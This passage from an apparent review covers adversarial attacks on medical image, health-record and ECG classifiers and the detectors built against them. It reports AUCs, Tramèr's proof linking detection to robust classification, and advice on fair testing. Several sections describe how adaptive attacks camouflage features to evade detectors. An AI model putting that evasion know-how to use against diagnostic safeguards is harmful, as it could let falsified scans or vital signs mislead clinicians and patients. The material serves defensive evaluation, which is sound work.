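Results for BIM and Carlini–Wagner were similar to those for PGD. Ma and colleagues report that the same kinds of detector often score below 80% against some attacks on photographs.

LID did worst against FGSM, the weakest attack, so a weaker attack is not always easier to detect. On skin images, LID scored 64.8% against FGSM, which is not far from guessing. The skin figures are the least certain, because the test set contained only 107 images before the researchers removed the ones the network had misclassified.

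All four detectors learned from attacked samples, but some depended on them more than others. The kernel density detector applies logistic regression to a single number, which can only preserve or reverse the order of the inputs, so the attacked samples barely affected its AUC. They mattered for choosing a threshold, which does not affect AUC. Everything the random forest learned about attacks came from examples of the same attack it then had to detect. Kernel density is the closest of the four to a true anomaly detector, and its high AUC is the most impressive result in the study.

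Detectors trained on only one attack, either FGSM or PGD, also detected each of the other three with an AUC of 100% on every dataset. But this test used the same images for training and evaluation, so the detectors had already learned the benign version of every image they were tested on. The result is therefore little evidence of how they would perform on new patients. The four attacks are also similar, since they all follow the same gradient within the same kind of perturbation budget.

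Ma and colleagues investigated why attacks on medical images are so easy to detect, using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image with most influence on a network's answer. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the highlighted region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, the region moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Medical images also produce simple features in the network's late layers, with activity in one small region, so a disturbance elsewhere stands out. This explanation is consistent with the AUCs, but it is based on only a few images.

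None of these attacks took the detector into account. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack confined to the diseased region might produce features that look normal and fool both the diagnostic network and the detector. Later attackers who knew about such detectors did get past them.

### When the change gets smaller

Most of these experiments used one fixed perturbation size, but *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) varied the size. The attacked models were trained to detect cancer in lung nodules on CT scans, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI scans. All three used VGG16, an older image network.

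PGD with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.7% on MRI. Each pair adds up to about 100%, probably because the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, which became correct. Miller and colleagues had pointed out this side effect.

Two of the five detectors were complete image networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, that learned to sort images into attacked and benign. The other three were simple classifiers that read features from a DenseNet-121. None of them used the victim's own features. They all trained on BIM attacks, and the researchers measured accuracy on equal numbers of benign and attacked images, so guessing would give 50%. Against PGD they scored as follows, with the budget in brackets:

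| Detector | CT (0.004) | CT (0.008) | Mammogram (0.004) | Mammogram (0.008) | MRI (0.004) | MRI (0.008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 80.5% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 96.9% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| SVM | 92.6% | 96.2% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 95.8% | 67.1% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 97.9% |

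Detection generally improved as the changes to the images got larger, and it got worse below 0.004. Joel and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because smaller changes also do less damage to the diagnosis. That is reasonable for the best detectors, but a maximum change of 0.004 was enough to reverse almost every diagnosis on mammograms, and the random forest detector classified only 67.1% of those images correctly.

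Training a detector on smaller changes made it more sensitive, but when the changes were too small, the altered images were so similar to the unaltered ones that the detector learned very little. A defender therefore has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be.

Joel and colleagues rank the random forest last overall, yet it came first on MRI at the larger budget. The SVM's MRI results are also odd, because at a budget of 0.008 it scored the same 84.1% against FGSM, PGD and BIM. The simplest explanation is that it flagged every attacked image and its only errors were false alarms, on about 32% of the benign scans. The random forest scored 97.9% against all three attacks, which by the same reasoning means false alarms on about 4% of benign scans. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference in false alarms, which would matter a great deal to a radiology department.

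The researchers then asked whether a detector works better together with adversarial training. They attacked half of the images with BIM and measured how often the diagnosis was right:

| | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammogram | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Combining the detector with adversarial training was better than no defence in every case, but it was the best choice only for CT. The detector alone did better on mammograms, and adversarial training alone did better on MRI. The combination is more of a safeguard for a hospital that does not know which of the two defences will be weak.

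The columns also measure different things. The detector's score leaves out attacked images that it flags and counts flagged benign images as errors. When the detector is nearly perfect, as it was on CT and mammograms, the score is the network's accuracy on untouched images. A network with adversarial training is also scored on its diagnoses of the attacked images. With a detector that scores 76%, about half of the patients in this test would still need a new scan.

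### Explanations as evidence

Attacks on hospital records are harder to detect because an attacker may change only a few entries. Watson and Al Moubayed looked for signs of attack in SHAP values, which explain a network's prediction by dividing it among the inputs.

Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk of death from age, lactate and blood pressure. The average risk is 10%, and this patient's is 40%, so the three inputs have to account for 30 percentage points between them. For every combination of inputs, one can estimate what the network would predict on average if it had only those:

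| Known inputs | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Age | 16% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Blood pressure | 12% |
| Age and lactate | 32% |
| Age and blood pressure | 18% |
| Lactate and blood pressure | 28% |
| All three | 40% |

The contribution of lactate depends on what is already known. Added first, it raises the risk by 10 points. Added after age alone or blood pressure alone, it raises it by 16, and added last, by 22. The three inputs can arrive in six orders, two of which put lactate first and two last, so its average contribution is (10 + 10 + 16 + 16 + 22 + 22)/6 = 16 points. The same calculation gives 9 points for age and 5 for blood pressure, and the three values add up to 30. The general formula for input $i$ out of $M$ is

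$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

where $S$ runs over every set of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. An X-ray has far too many pixels for this, so Watson and Al Moubayed used GradientSHAP, an approximation based on gradients.

SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so an attack that moves the prediction has to change them. If an attacker alters only the blood pressure and the risk falls to 15%, the values might become 9, 16 and −20. The other two inputs still raise the predicted risk, but the −20 for blood pressure cancels most of their effect. Whether a detector can flag this depends on how often patients with unaltered records have a similar pattern.

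The effect was visible on X-rays, where the influential pixels formed clusters in the chest in the original image and were scattered after an attack. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues observed on other data using a different method, Grad-CAM.

### Learning the attack or learning what is normal

Watson and Al Moubayed built two kinds of detector on the SHAP values. The supervised detectors were a small ordinary network and a convolutional network (a type designed for images), both trained on benign and attacked samples.

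The alternative was an autoencoder, which is trained only on benign SHAP values to compress them into a short code and rebuild them from it. Since the code is too short to hold everything, the autoencoder learns the patterns that benign patients share. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a loss term that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. On the intensive-care records, the VAE's code had five numbers.

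The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original values and the rebuilt ones. If a VAE rebuilds 9, 16 and 5 as 8, 15 and 6, the score is 1. If its training data contained no large negative values for blood pressure and it rebuilds 9, 16 and −20 as 7, 12 and 4, the score is about 199. An SVM then classified which scores were too high. It needed attacked samples to do this, so even this detector did not rely entirely on benign data.

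The records came from MIMIC-III and the Chinese dataset, and LAVA generated the attacks on them. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from the same Boston hospital. The attacked network was a DenseNet-121 that detected an enlarged heart with 82% accuracy, and PGD and Carlini–Wagner (C–W) generated the attacks. The table shows how often each detector was right, and its last two columns cover attacks absent from the training data.

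| Detector | MIMIC-III | Chinese records | X-ray, PGD | X-ray, C–W | Trained on PGD, tested on C–W | Trained on C–W, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 77% | 81% | 99% | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Convolutional network | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| Autoencoder | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| VAE | 66% | 53% | 88% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 66% |

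The supervised detectors were almost perfect on the attack they were trained on but close to useless on another. The VAE was less accurate on the first attack, but its accuracy hardly changed on the second. Its 86% to 88% is the more useful result because a hospital cannot know which attack it will face.

The VAE did not have this advantage on records, where it scored 66% and 53%, no better than kernel density. The headline figures for records come from the supervised network and a known attack. Only the X-ray results support the paper's title, which promises detection that does not depend on the attack. Watson and Al Moubayed point out that LAVA makes a few carefully chosen changes, so it disturbs the SHAP values less. LAVA also left many predictions correct, and the detector may have little to find in a record whose prediction has not changed.

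Kernel density looks much weaker here than in the study by Ma and colleagues, where its AUC was above 99%. An AUC that high would normally allow an accuracy well over 90%, but kernel density reached only 83% or 84% on these X-rays. The victim's architecture, the disease and the data were all different, so the near-perfect scores may not be a general property of medical images. The further drop to 72% and 66% may simply come from the threshold, because a threshold set on one attack can give poor accuracy on another even if the attacked inputs still score as more unusual than the benign ones.

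The autoencoder-based detectors were also more likely to misjudge X-rays with an enlarged heart. These made up 29% of the data but 40% of the errors, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to be misjudged as the other X-rays. Watson and Al Moubayed attributed this to the smaller number of such images. They left attackers who try to keep the SHAP values normal to future work.

### A bell curve around benign features

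Other detectors skip the explanations and model the victim's features directly, without any attacked samples. Dong and colleagues describe one that fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell curves, to benign features from the second-last layer and rejects inputs that are improbable under it. With a single bell curve, this amounts to measuring the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(x) = (z(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu)$$

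Here $\mu$ is the average of the benign features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input with the values 1 and 1 has a squared distance of about 1. An input with the values 1 and −1 is at the same straight-line distance from the average, but its squared distance is 20, because benign inputs almost never have one feature high and the other low. A detector can therefore use correlations that the simple squared distance in the earlier worked example ignored.

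Mahalanobis detectors can fail badly outside medicine. In *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*, one averaged an AUC of 53.25% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the claim by Ma and colleagues that attacks are harder to detect on photographs than on medical images, although the networks and attacks also differ.

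All these detectors also need a store or summary of benign features. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* warns that such reference data may contain sensitive information, and that features drift over time and with changes of hardware, firmware or location. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the detector might therefore flag ordinary patients until someone refits it.

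### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports the strongest recent figures for medical images, using neither the network's internal features nor a second model. The method adds a little random noise to the input and compares the network's outputs before and after. The noise should barely change the output for a benign image. In an attacked image, it should disrupt the precise pattern the attack depends on and push the output back towards that of the unaltered image.

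The detector's threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in the network's answers on benign images. If that standard deviation is 0.04, the threshold is 0.08. A benign X-ray whose probability of pneumonia goes from 0.95 to 0.93 when noise is added passes, while an attacked one that goes from 0.35 to 0.88 exceeds the threshold. The detector adds noise eight separate times and uses the median, in case one sample happens to resemble an attack.

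The tests covered three architectures on chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. On average, the method flagged 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of benign ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal images. A Mahalanobis detector was less accurate on every network and raised more false alarms.

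These averages exclude both attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the network had misclassified before any attack. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included both for one chest X-ray network, recall fell to 86.1%, but the false positive rate was still 3.0%. The drop in recall is less serious than it sounds because a failed attack does not harm the patient.

A bigger problem is that their attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. The altered images therefore lay just across the boundary between the two answers, where a little noise can easily push them back. An attacker could continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer, as happened with PGD in the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues. Noise also does not always undo an attack, as Han and colleagues found with their altered ECGs. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can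 craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not try to craft one themselves.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to text in *Learning to Discriminate Adversarial Examples by Sensitivity Inconsistency in IoHT Systems*. They remove the most influential words one at a time and record how much the prediction changes. The change is usually larger for an attacked text, and a classifier trained on these changes flagged up to 99.7% of attacked texts. They present the method as protection for medical records and prescriptions, but tested it on film reviews, news articles and Yelp reviews. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and negations, and removing one word from a genuine note can reverse its meaning, as with "no" in "no sign of pneumonia".

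*Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) reports an average accuracy above 98%. Its detectors use data from 54 people to learn the characteristics of a person's heartbeat across seven physical activities, and they look for altered stretches shorter than a second. The researchers emulated the tampering themselves and trained the detectors on it. The result is therefore comparable to that of Watson and Al Moubayed's supervised detectors, which did equally well until the attack changed.

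Stricter tests have begun to appear. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on patient monitors, sets each detector's threshold on benign data to meet a target false alarm rate, then keeps that threshold for the test and reports the actual false alarm rate. The benchmark first inserted attacks into recordings from before a monitor's alarm, whereas the genuine medical emergencies came after it, so a model could have told the two apart by timing alone. The experiments on distinguishing attacks from emergencies therefore also include attacks inserted after the alarm.

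The benchmark compares the learned detectors with a check that needs no neural network. Every heartbeat on an ECG should produce a pulse at the finger or another measuring site within 80 to 600 milliseconds, and the heart rate from the ECG should match the pulse rate. An attacker who falsifies only one of the two signals is likely to cause a mismatch, even if the falsified signal looks normal by itself.

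## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the high AUCs for feature-based detectors came from tests in which the attacker tried to fool only the victim model. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, must alter the input so that the model makes a wrong prediction and the anomaly score stays below the detector's threshold. Those tests show that attackers who ignored the detector were usually caught, but they don't measure how hard it is to fool the model and evade the detector with the same input.

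A small example shows what the second condition can cost. Take the earlier Mahalanobis example, in which two features have a correlation of 0.9, and suppose the detector flags any input with a squared distance above 6, which about 5% of benign inputs exceed. The diagnosis changes if the first feature minus half the second rises by 1. For an average patient, these changes would all be enough:

| Change in first feature | Change in second feature | Size of change | Squared distance |
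|---|---|---|---|
| +0.80 | −0.40 | 0.89 | 7.2 (flagged) |
| +0.92 | −0.16 | 0.93 | just under 6 |
| +1.57 | +1.14 | 1.94 | 2.9 |

The smallest change that fools the network sets off the detector, but one that is 4% larger does not. A change about twice as large can make the input look like an ordinary patient, because both features rise together as they do in benign data. The detector therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, and the attack fails only if the change required exceeds the perturbation budget. A real network has thousands of features that the attacker cannot set independently, so researchers have to measure the required change by experiment.

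### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew its type and training method, and one who had the detector itself. All ten detectors failed against the third attacker.

Six of the detectors also did much worse than their designers had believed against attackers who did not know about them, often because the original tests used weak attacks. For example, a detector that read the network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught only 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of benign ones.

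The table shows how much larger the average change had to be to get past some of the detectors, measured as a straight-line distance.

| Detector | Images | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" class in the network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
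| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the same input through the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the input if the answers vary. On images of digits, people could begin to notice the changes needed to evade the dropout or kernel density detector. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible even when they were five times as large.

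Kernel density worked well on medical images in the study by Ma and colleagues, but it failed on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the altered photograph had a higher density than the original, even though the attacker had not tried to hide the change.

Another detector worked on images of digits because ordinary attacks slightly brightened the pixels around the edge, which are nearly always black. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. Retinal photographs also tend to have a black surround, so a detector trained on them might learn the same shortcut.

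Carlini and Wagner's experiment with dropout shows how a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images in their first adaptive attack. They then worked out why that attack had failed and designed one that succeeded 98% of the time.

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence tested it against an adaptive attacker, but often not well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them. Many of the original tests reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, and all the original tests were more complicated than the attacks that worked. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

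One of the thirteen, which closely resembles the medical detector by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the network's raw scores change too much. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues observed that ordinary attacks leave an image either just across the boundary between two answers, where noise easily changes the answer back, or in a region where the network is abnormally confident. Their own attack produced images with normal confidence and normal resistance to noise. The classifier got all of these images wrong, and the detector flagged none of them.

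This shows that a high detection rate against ordinary attacks is weak evidence that this kind of detector works. It does not prove that the medical detector would fail, since that detector compares final probabilities instead of raw scores and nobody has reported attacking it this way.

### Hiding among normal medical images

Ma and colleagues had found attacks on medical images unusually easy to detect. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) asked why, and whether an attacker could avoid detection.

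Their explanation starts with the gradient that an ordinary attack follows. In a network with two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to feature $z_i$ in the second-last layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0}-w_{i1})$$

for an image whose correct class is 1. Here $p_1$ is the probability the network gives to class 1, and $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ are the weights that connect the feature to the two classes. The probability changes during the attack, but the weights do not. Every step therefore pushes the features in the same direction, and they end up far from those of any benign image.

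An attack can move a network's features further for medical images than for natural images. In one test, researchers changed each pixel by at most 1/256 to raise the average activation of a late layer as much as possible. The average rose from 0.38 to 2.05 for retinal images, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for CIFAR-10. This sensitivity makes careless attacks easy to detect, but it also gives an attacker more freedom to make the features look normal. Yao and colleagues added a second goal to existing attacks, which is to keep the features in every layer close to those of normal images from the target class.

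They tested this on models that detect diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia, using public collections of 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays. After training the victim models and the detectors, they had at most about 220 retinal images and 350 X-rays left for the final test. The table shows the AUC of six detectors against BIM with a budget of 1/256, when the victim was a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, adaptive attack | Chest, ordinary attack | Chest, adaptive attack |
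|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0% | 74.2% | 100% | 73.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% | 6.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| LID | 99.8% | 78.3% | 100% | 48.6% |
| SVM | 99.5% | 28.6% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Neural network | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 31.8% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 58.9% | 37.4% | 49.9% | 26.1% |

The adaptive attack still changed 99.5% of the retinal diagnoses and 90.9% of the chest diagnoses. Kernel density and LID kept some ability to detect it on retinal images, but an AUC of 74% is of little practical use. At the only reported operating point, kernel density's recall on retinal images fell from 96.8% to 20.5%.

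Many of the AUCs are below 50%, which means the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than benign ones. At an AUC of 0%, the detector still separates the two groups perfectly, but ranks them in reverse. In the earlier example with 100 independent measurements, benign patients had a squared distance of about 100, give or take 14. An input that scored 10 would be closer to the average than any real patient. A defender could therefore catch this version of the attack by also flagging images that look too normal. That would probably not help for long, since an attacker who knew about the new rule could aim for an ordinary score instead of the lowest possible one.

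The attacker needed the victim model's weights and a set of normal images to learn what normal features look like, but not the detector. Yao and colleagues also tried the attack knowing only the victim's architecture, with a larger perturbation budget of 4/256. For the retinal ResNet-50, the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 100% to 9.1% and that of kernel density from 98.7% to 78.0%. But avoiding the detector without the weights made the attack less successful, and it changed 68.2% of diagnoses, compared with 83.2% for ordinary BIM.

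The researchers compared their general attack with others aimed at a single detector. An attack designed to evade LID left its AUC on retinal images at 93.4%, whereas the general attack reduced it to 78.3%. A team that had tried only the LID-specific attack could have concluded that LID was robust. However, an attack designed for kernel density cut that detector's AUC to 51.6%, while the general attack cut it only to 74.2%. No single adaptive attack is the hardest test for every detector. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) later used the same approach and also covers 3D scans.

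### Five medical defences

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences with the same budgets their designers used. Only two, MGM and GMM, include a detector. MGM fits a single bell curve to benign features from the victim's last hidden layer. GMM uses a separate curve for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The other three try to make the victim model more robust. The table shows accuracy with each defence in place.

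| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM (detector) | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| GMM (detector and adversarial training) | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM (detector and adversarial training) | Retinal cross-section | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Ensemble of hardened networks | Lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise remover inside the network | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
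| RBF (extra layers in the network) | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

The MGM result is the clearest evidence against using a detector alone. MGM's AUC, the measure its designers had used, fell from 96.9% to 0%. GMM was harder to defeat, and Levy and colleagues write that its adversarial training kept them from using the approach that had worked on MGM. The combination of detector and adversarial training still failed on more than 80% of inputs, but the original attack had already made it fail about half the time.

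For four of the defences, the attacker had access to both the victim model and the defence. The noise remover's designers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so the researchers trained surrogates with the same architecture and transferred the attack. They argue that full access is realistic because an attacker could buy a commercial product and extract the model from it. Extraction is plausible for software a hospital installs, but harder if the model runs only on the manufacturer's server.

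Levy and colleagues conclude that these defences provide no security. This is fair for MGM, the ensemble and the noise remover, but too strong for GMM and RBF, which kept some of their accuracy. They replaced the victim networks in the ensemble and in some of the RBF tests because the published designs performed poorly on their data, so those tests did not evaluate the defences exactly as published. They recommend securing hospital networks and using digital signatures instead of relying on detectors.

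### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

These experiments show that particular detectors failed, but not whether a better one would succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection and robust classification are closer in difficulty than they seem. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a robust classifier must still find the right answer.

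Consider a system that combines a classifier with a detector, so it either gives a diagnosis or rejects the input. It is robust for a patient at distance ε if it diagnoses the original input $x$ correctly and, for every input within ε of $x$, either gives the correct diagnosis or rejects. From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. If the system accepts an input, return its diagnosis.
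2. If the system rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and return the diagnosis for that one.

The proof is short. Suppose an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $\hat{x}$, a distance of at most ε/2. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, its diagnosis is correct, because $\hat{x}$ lies within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will succeed, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but

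$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within ε of the original, and the system's diagnosis for it must be correct.

For example, a system robust to changes of 8 grey levels per pixel would yield a classifier robust to changes of 4. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

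Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject more benign inputs. So a detector can protect against changes up to twice as large as a classifier alone can withstand, but not much larger.

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because an X-ray has too many pixels for anyone to search every image within a given distance of it, and finding one that the detector accepts may be intractable. The theorem therefore does not show that robust detection is impossible, or that a good detector would give hospitals a practical robust classifier. If slow computation could make classifiers much more robust, a good detector might exist even though no fast classifier matches it. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits how robust classifiers can be, and his construction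 needs no extra data.

The proof also requires a true distance, which is the same in both directions. In the experiments by Elnawawy and colleagues, false glucose readings after a meal had to lie between 180 and 499 mg/dL, so an attacker could replace 60 with 200 but not 200 with 60. The proof therefore does not apply directly to an attack defined by such a rule. It also does not cover stickers like the patch in the experiments by Finlayson and colleagues if their size is measured as the number of neighbouring pixels they cover.

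### What the theorem implies for published detectors

Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors, calculated how robust a classifier each would imply, and compared that with the best robust classifiers known at the time. Twelve implied a classifier far better than any of these, though none of their designers had claimed such an advance. The table below shows five of the 14. The third column is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the classifier and detector together would handle correctly at distance ε, and the last is the accuracy of the best classifier at ε/2.

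| Detector | Images and ε | Claimed with detector | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Digits, 4.2 ($L_2$) | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, 2.7 ($L_2$) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2.9 ($L_2$) | 75% | 30% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr treated the results reported for these detectors as claims about every possible attack, although most of the results covered only particular attacks. The designers might object to this, but a detector has to withstand every attack within the budget to be secure.

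Passing the check is not evidence of robustness. The robustness claimed for the noise test was lower than the best classifier could achieve, so the claim looked plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's detection rate to zero.

The survey covered digits and everyday photographs, not medical images. Many medical studies use budgets near 1/255. At that size, the theorem implies a classifier robust to changes of half a grey level, a much less surprising claim than one about 20/255. The check is therefore most useful for medical detectors that claim to withstand large changes.

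For defences with a mathematical guarantee, practical results closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one such detector handled 37% of images correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, and one such classifier reached 39% at up to 4/255.

### How defenders respond

A hospital can keep its detector secret, but this helped little in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. When an attacker had to work from a separately trained copy of an undefended network for digits, the average change rose from 2.05 to 5.1. Adding a detector that was also unknown to the attacker raised it only to 5.3, so keeping the network secret helped far more than keeping the detector secret. An attacker with 5% of the training data could build a good enough imitation of the kernel density detector. Yao and colleagues' attack succeeded less often without the victim's weights, which suggests that secrecy is still worth having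 against outsiders.

Another option is to limit how often anyone can submit inputs. An attacker without gradients may need a very large number of queries, and a stream of nearly identical scans should look suspicious. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attack that uses only the final diagnosis can match one that uses gradients if it makes enough queries, so a limit removes a real threat. It does not stop someone who has a copy of the product or transfers an attack from a surrogate. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues relied on repeated queries, so their results do not show how much a limit would help.

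The evidence for randomness as a defence is stronger. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, dropout was the only one they did not consider completely broken. An attacker who cannot predict the random choices must find a change that works for nearly all of them. But randomness can introduce errors. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered image of a digit to one randomised classifier, it gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. In a hospital, a second reading of the same scan could produce a different diagnosis even without an attack.

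A patient's measurements have to be consistent with each other, which allows a defence that isn't available for photographs. Whether this helps depends on how many of the signals the attacker controls. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* tested it on recordings from 627 intensive care alarms, each with an ECG and a pulse signal. When an attacker replaced both signals with a matching pair from an earlier time, or sped up or slowed down both together, six learned detectors had AUCs of 49% to 55%, about what guessing would give. Checking that the heartbeat and the pulse agreed did not solve the problem, because these attacks keep the two signals consistent.

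The check performed poorly even when the attacker changed only the pulse signal. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for guessing and 0.90 for the best learned detector. Requiring the ECG and the pulse to agree can also do harm. Some monitors reduce false alarms by sounding only when both signals show a problem. When the attacker replayed an old pulse signal, such a monitor lost 38% of its heart-rate alarms on recordings of genuine emergencies. Replaying both signals raised the loss to 48%.

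These attackers did not adapt to the detector, and the alarms used fixed rules, not a neural network. Replay is closer to forgery than to the small changes in most evasion attacks, but it is a serious problem for anomaly detection because an old recording of a real patient contains nothing physiologically abnormal. Consistency checks are more promising when the attacker controls one of many measurements or has to invent values that fit together.

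Defenders can also argue that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which detects attacked inputs by how easily their classification changes, acknowledges that an attacker could evade it by making the wrong answer more confident. Doing so requires a larger change to the input, which a different kind of detector might catch. This argument is reasonable where the extra change becomes visible, as with the handwritten digits, but less convincing for medical images, since Yao and colleagues got past several detectors at once with a change of about one grey level. A detector may still be worthwhile against attackers who don't know about it and use a standard attack, and its main drawback is then false alarms.

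### How to test a detector fairly

The researchers who broke these defences also recommended better ways to test them:

- Finish the detector first, then design an attack against it. If the designers change the detector afterwards, they need a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares this to evaluating a model on test data it has not seen.
- Attack the classifier and the detector together, using a strong method with many steps. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on FGSM, which its inventors did not design as a strong attack.
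- Try several attacks and count an image as lost if any of them succeeds. If three attacks each succeed on a different 30% of images, the average is 30%, but a determined attacker could succeed on 90%.
- Keep the attack simple, and investigate why it fails. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack worked on all thirteen defences and concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of test.
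- Report recall together with the false positive rate, preferably when the detector flags only 1% of benign inputs.
- Report how often the attack fooled the classifier and check that it stayed within its budget. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that a detector can otherwise get credit for the weakness of the attack.
- Use more than one dataset and release the code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves.

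Some recent work on general images tests detectors against attackers who know about them. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, is tested against attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes a test against an informed attacker.

Medical research has been slower to test detectors against adaptive attacks. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try one, and *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* excludes attackers who query the detector. No medical detector from 2025 or 2026 appears to have passed a strong adaptive test, but few teams seem to have run one, so the lack of successes is only weak evidence that a robust medical detector cannot be built.

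## Training a detector on selected patients

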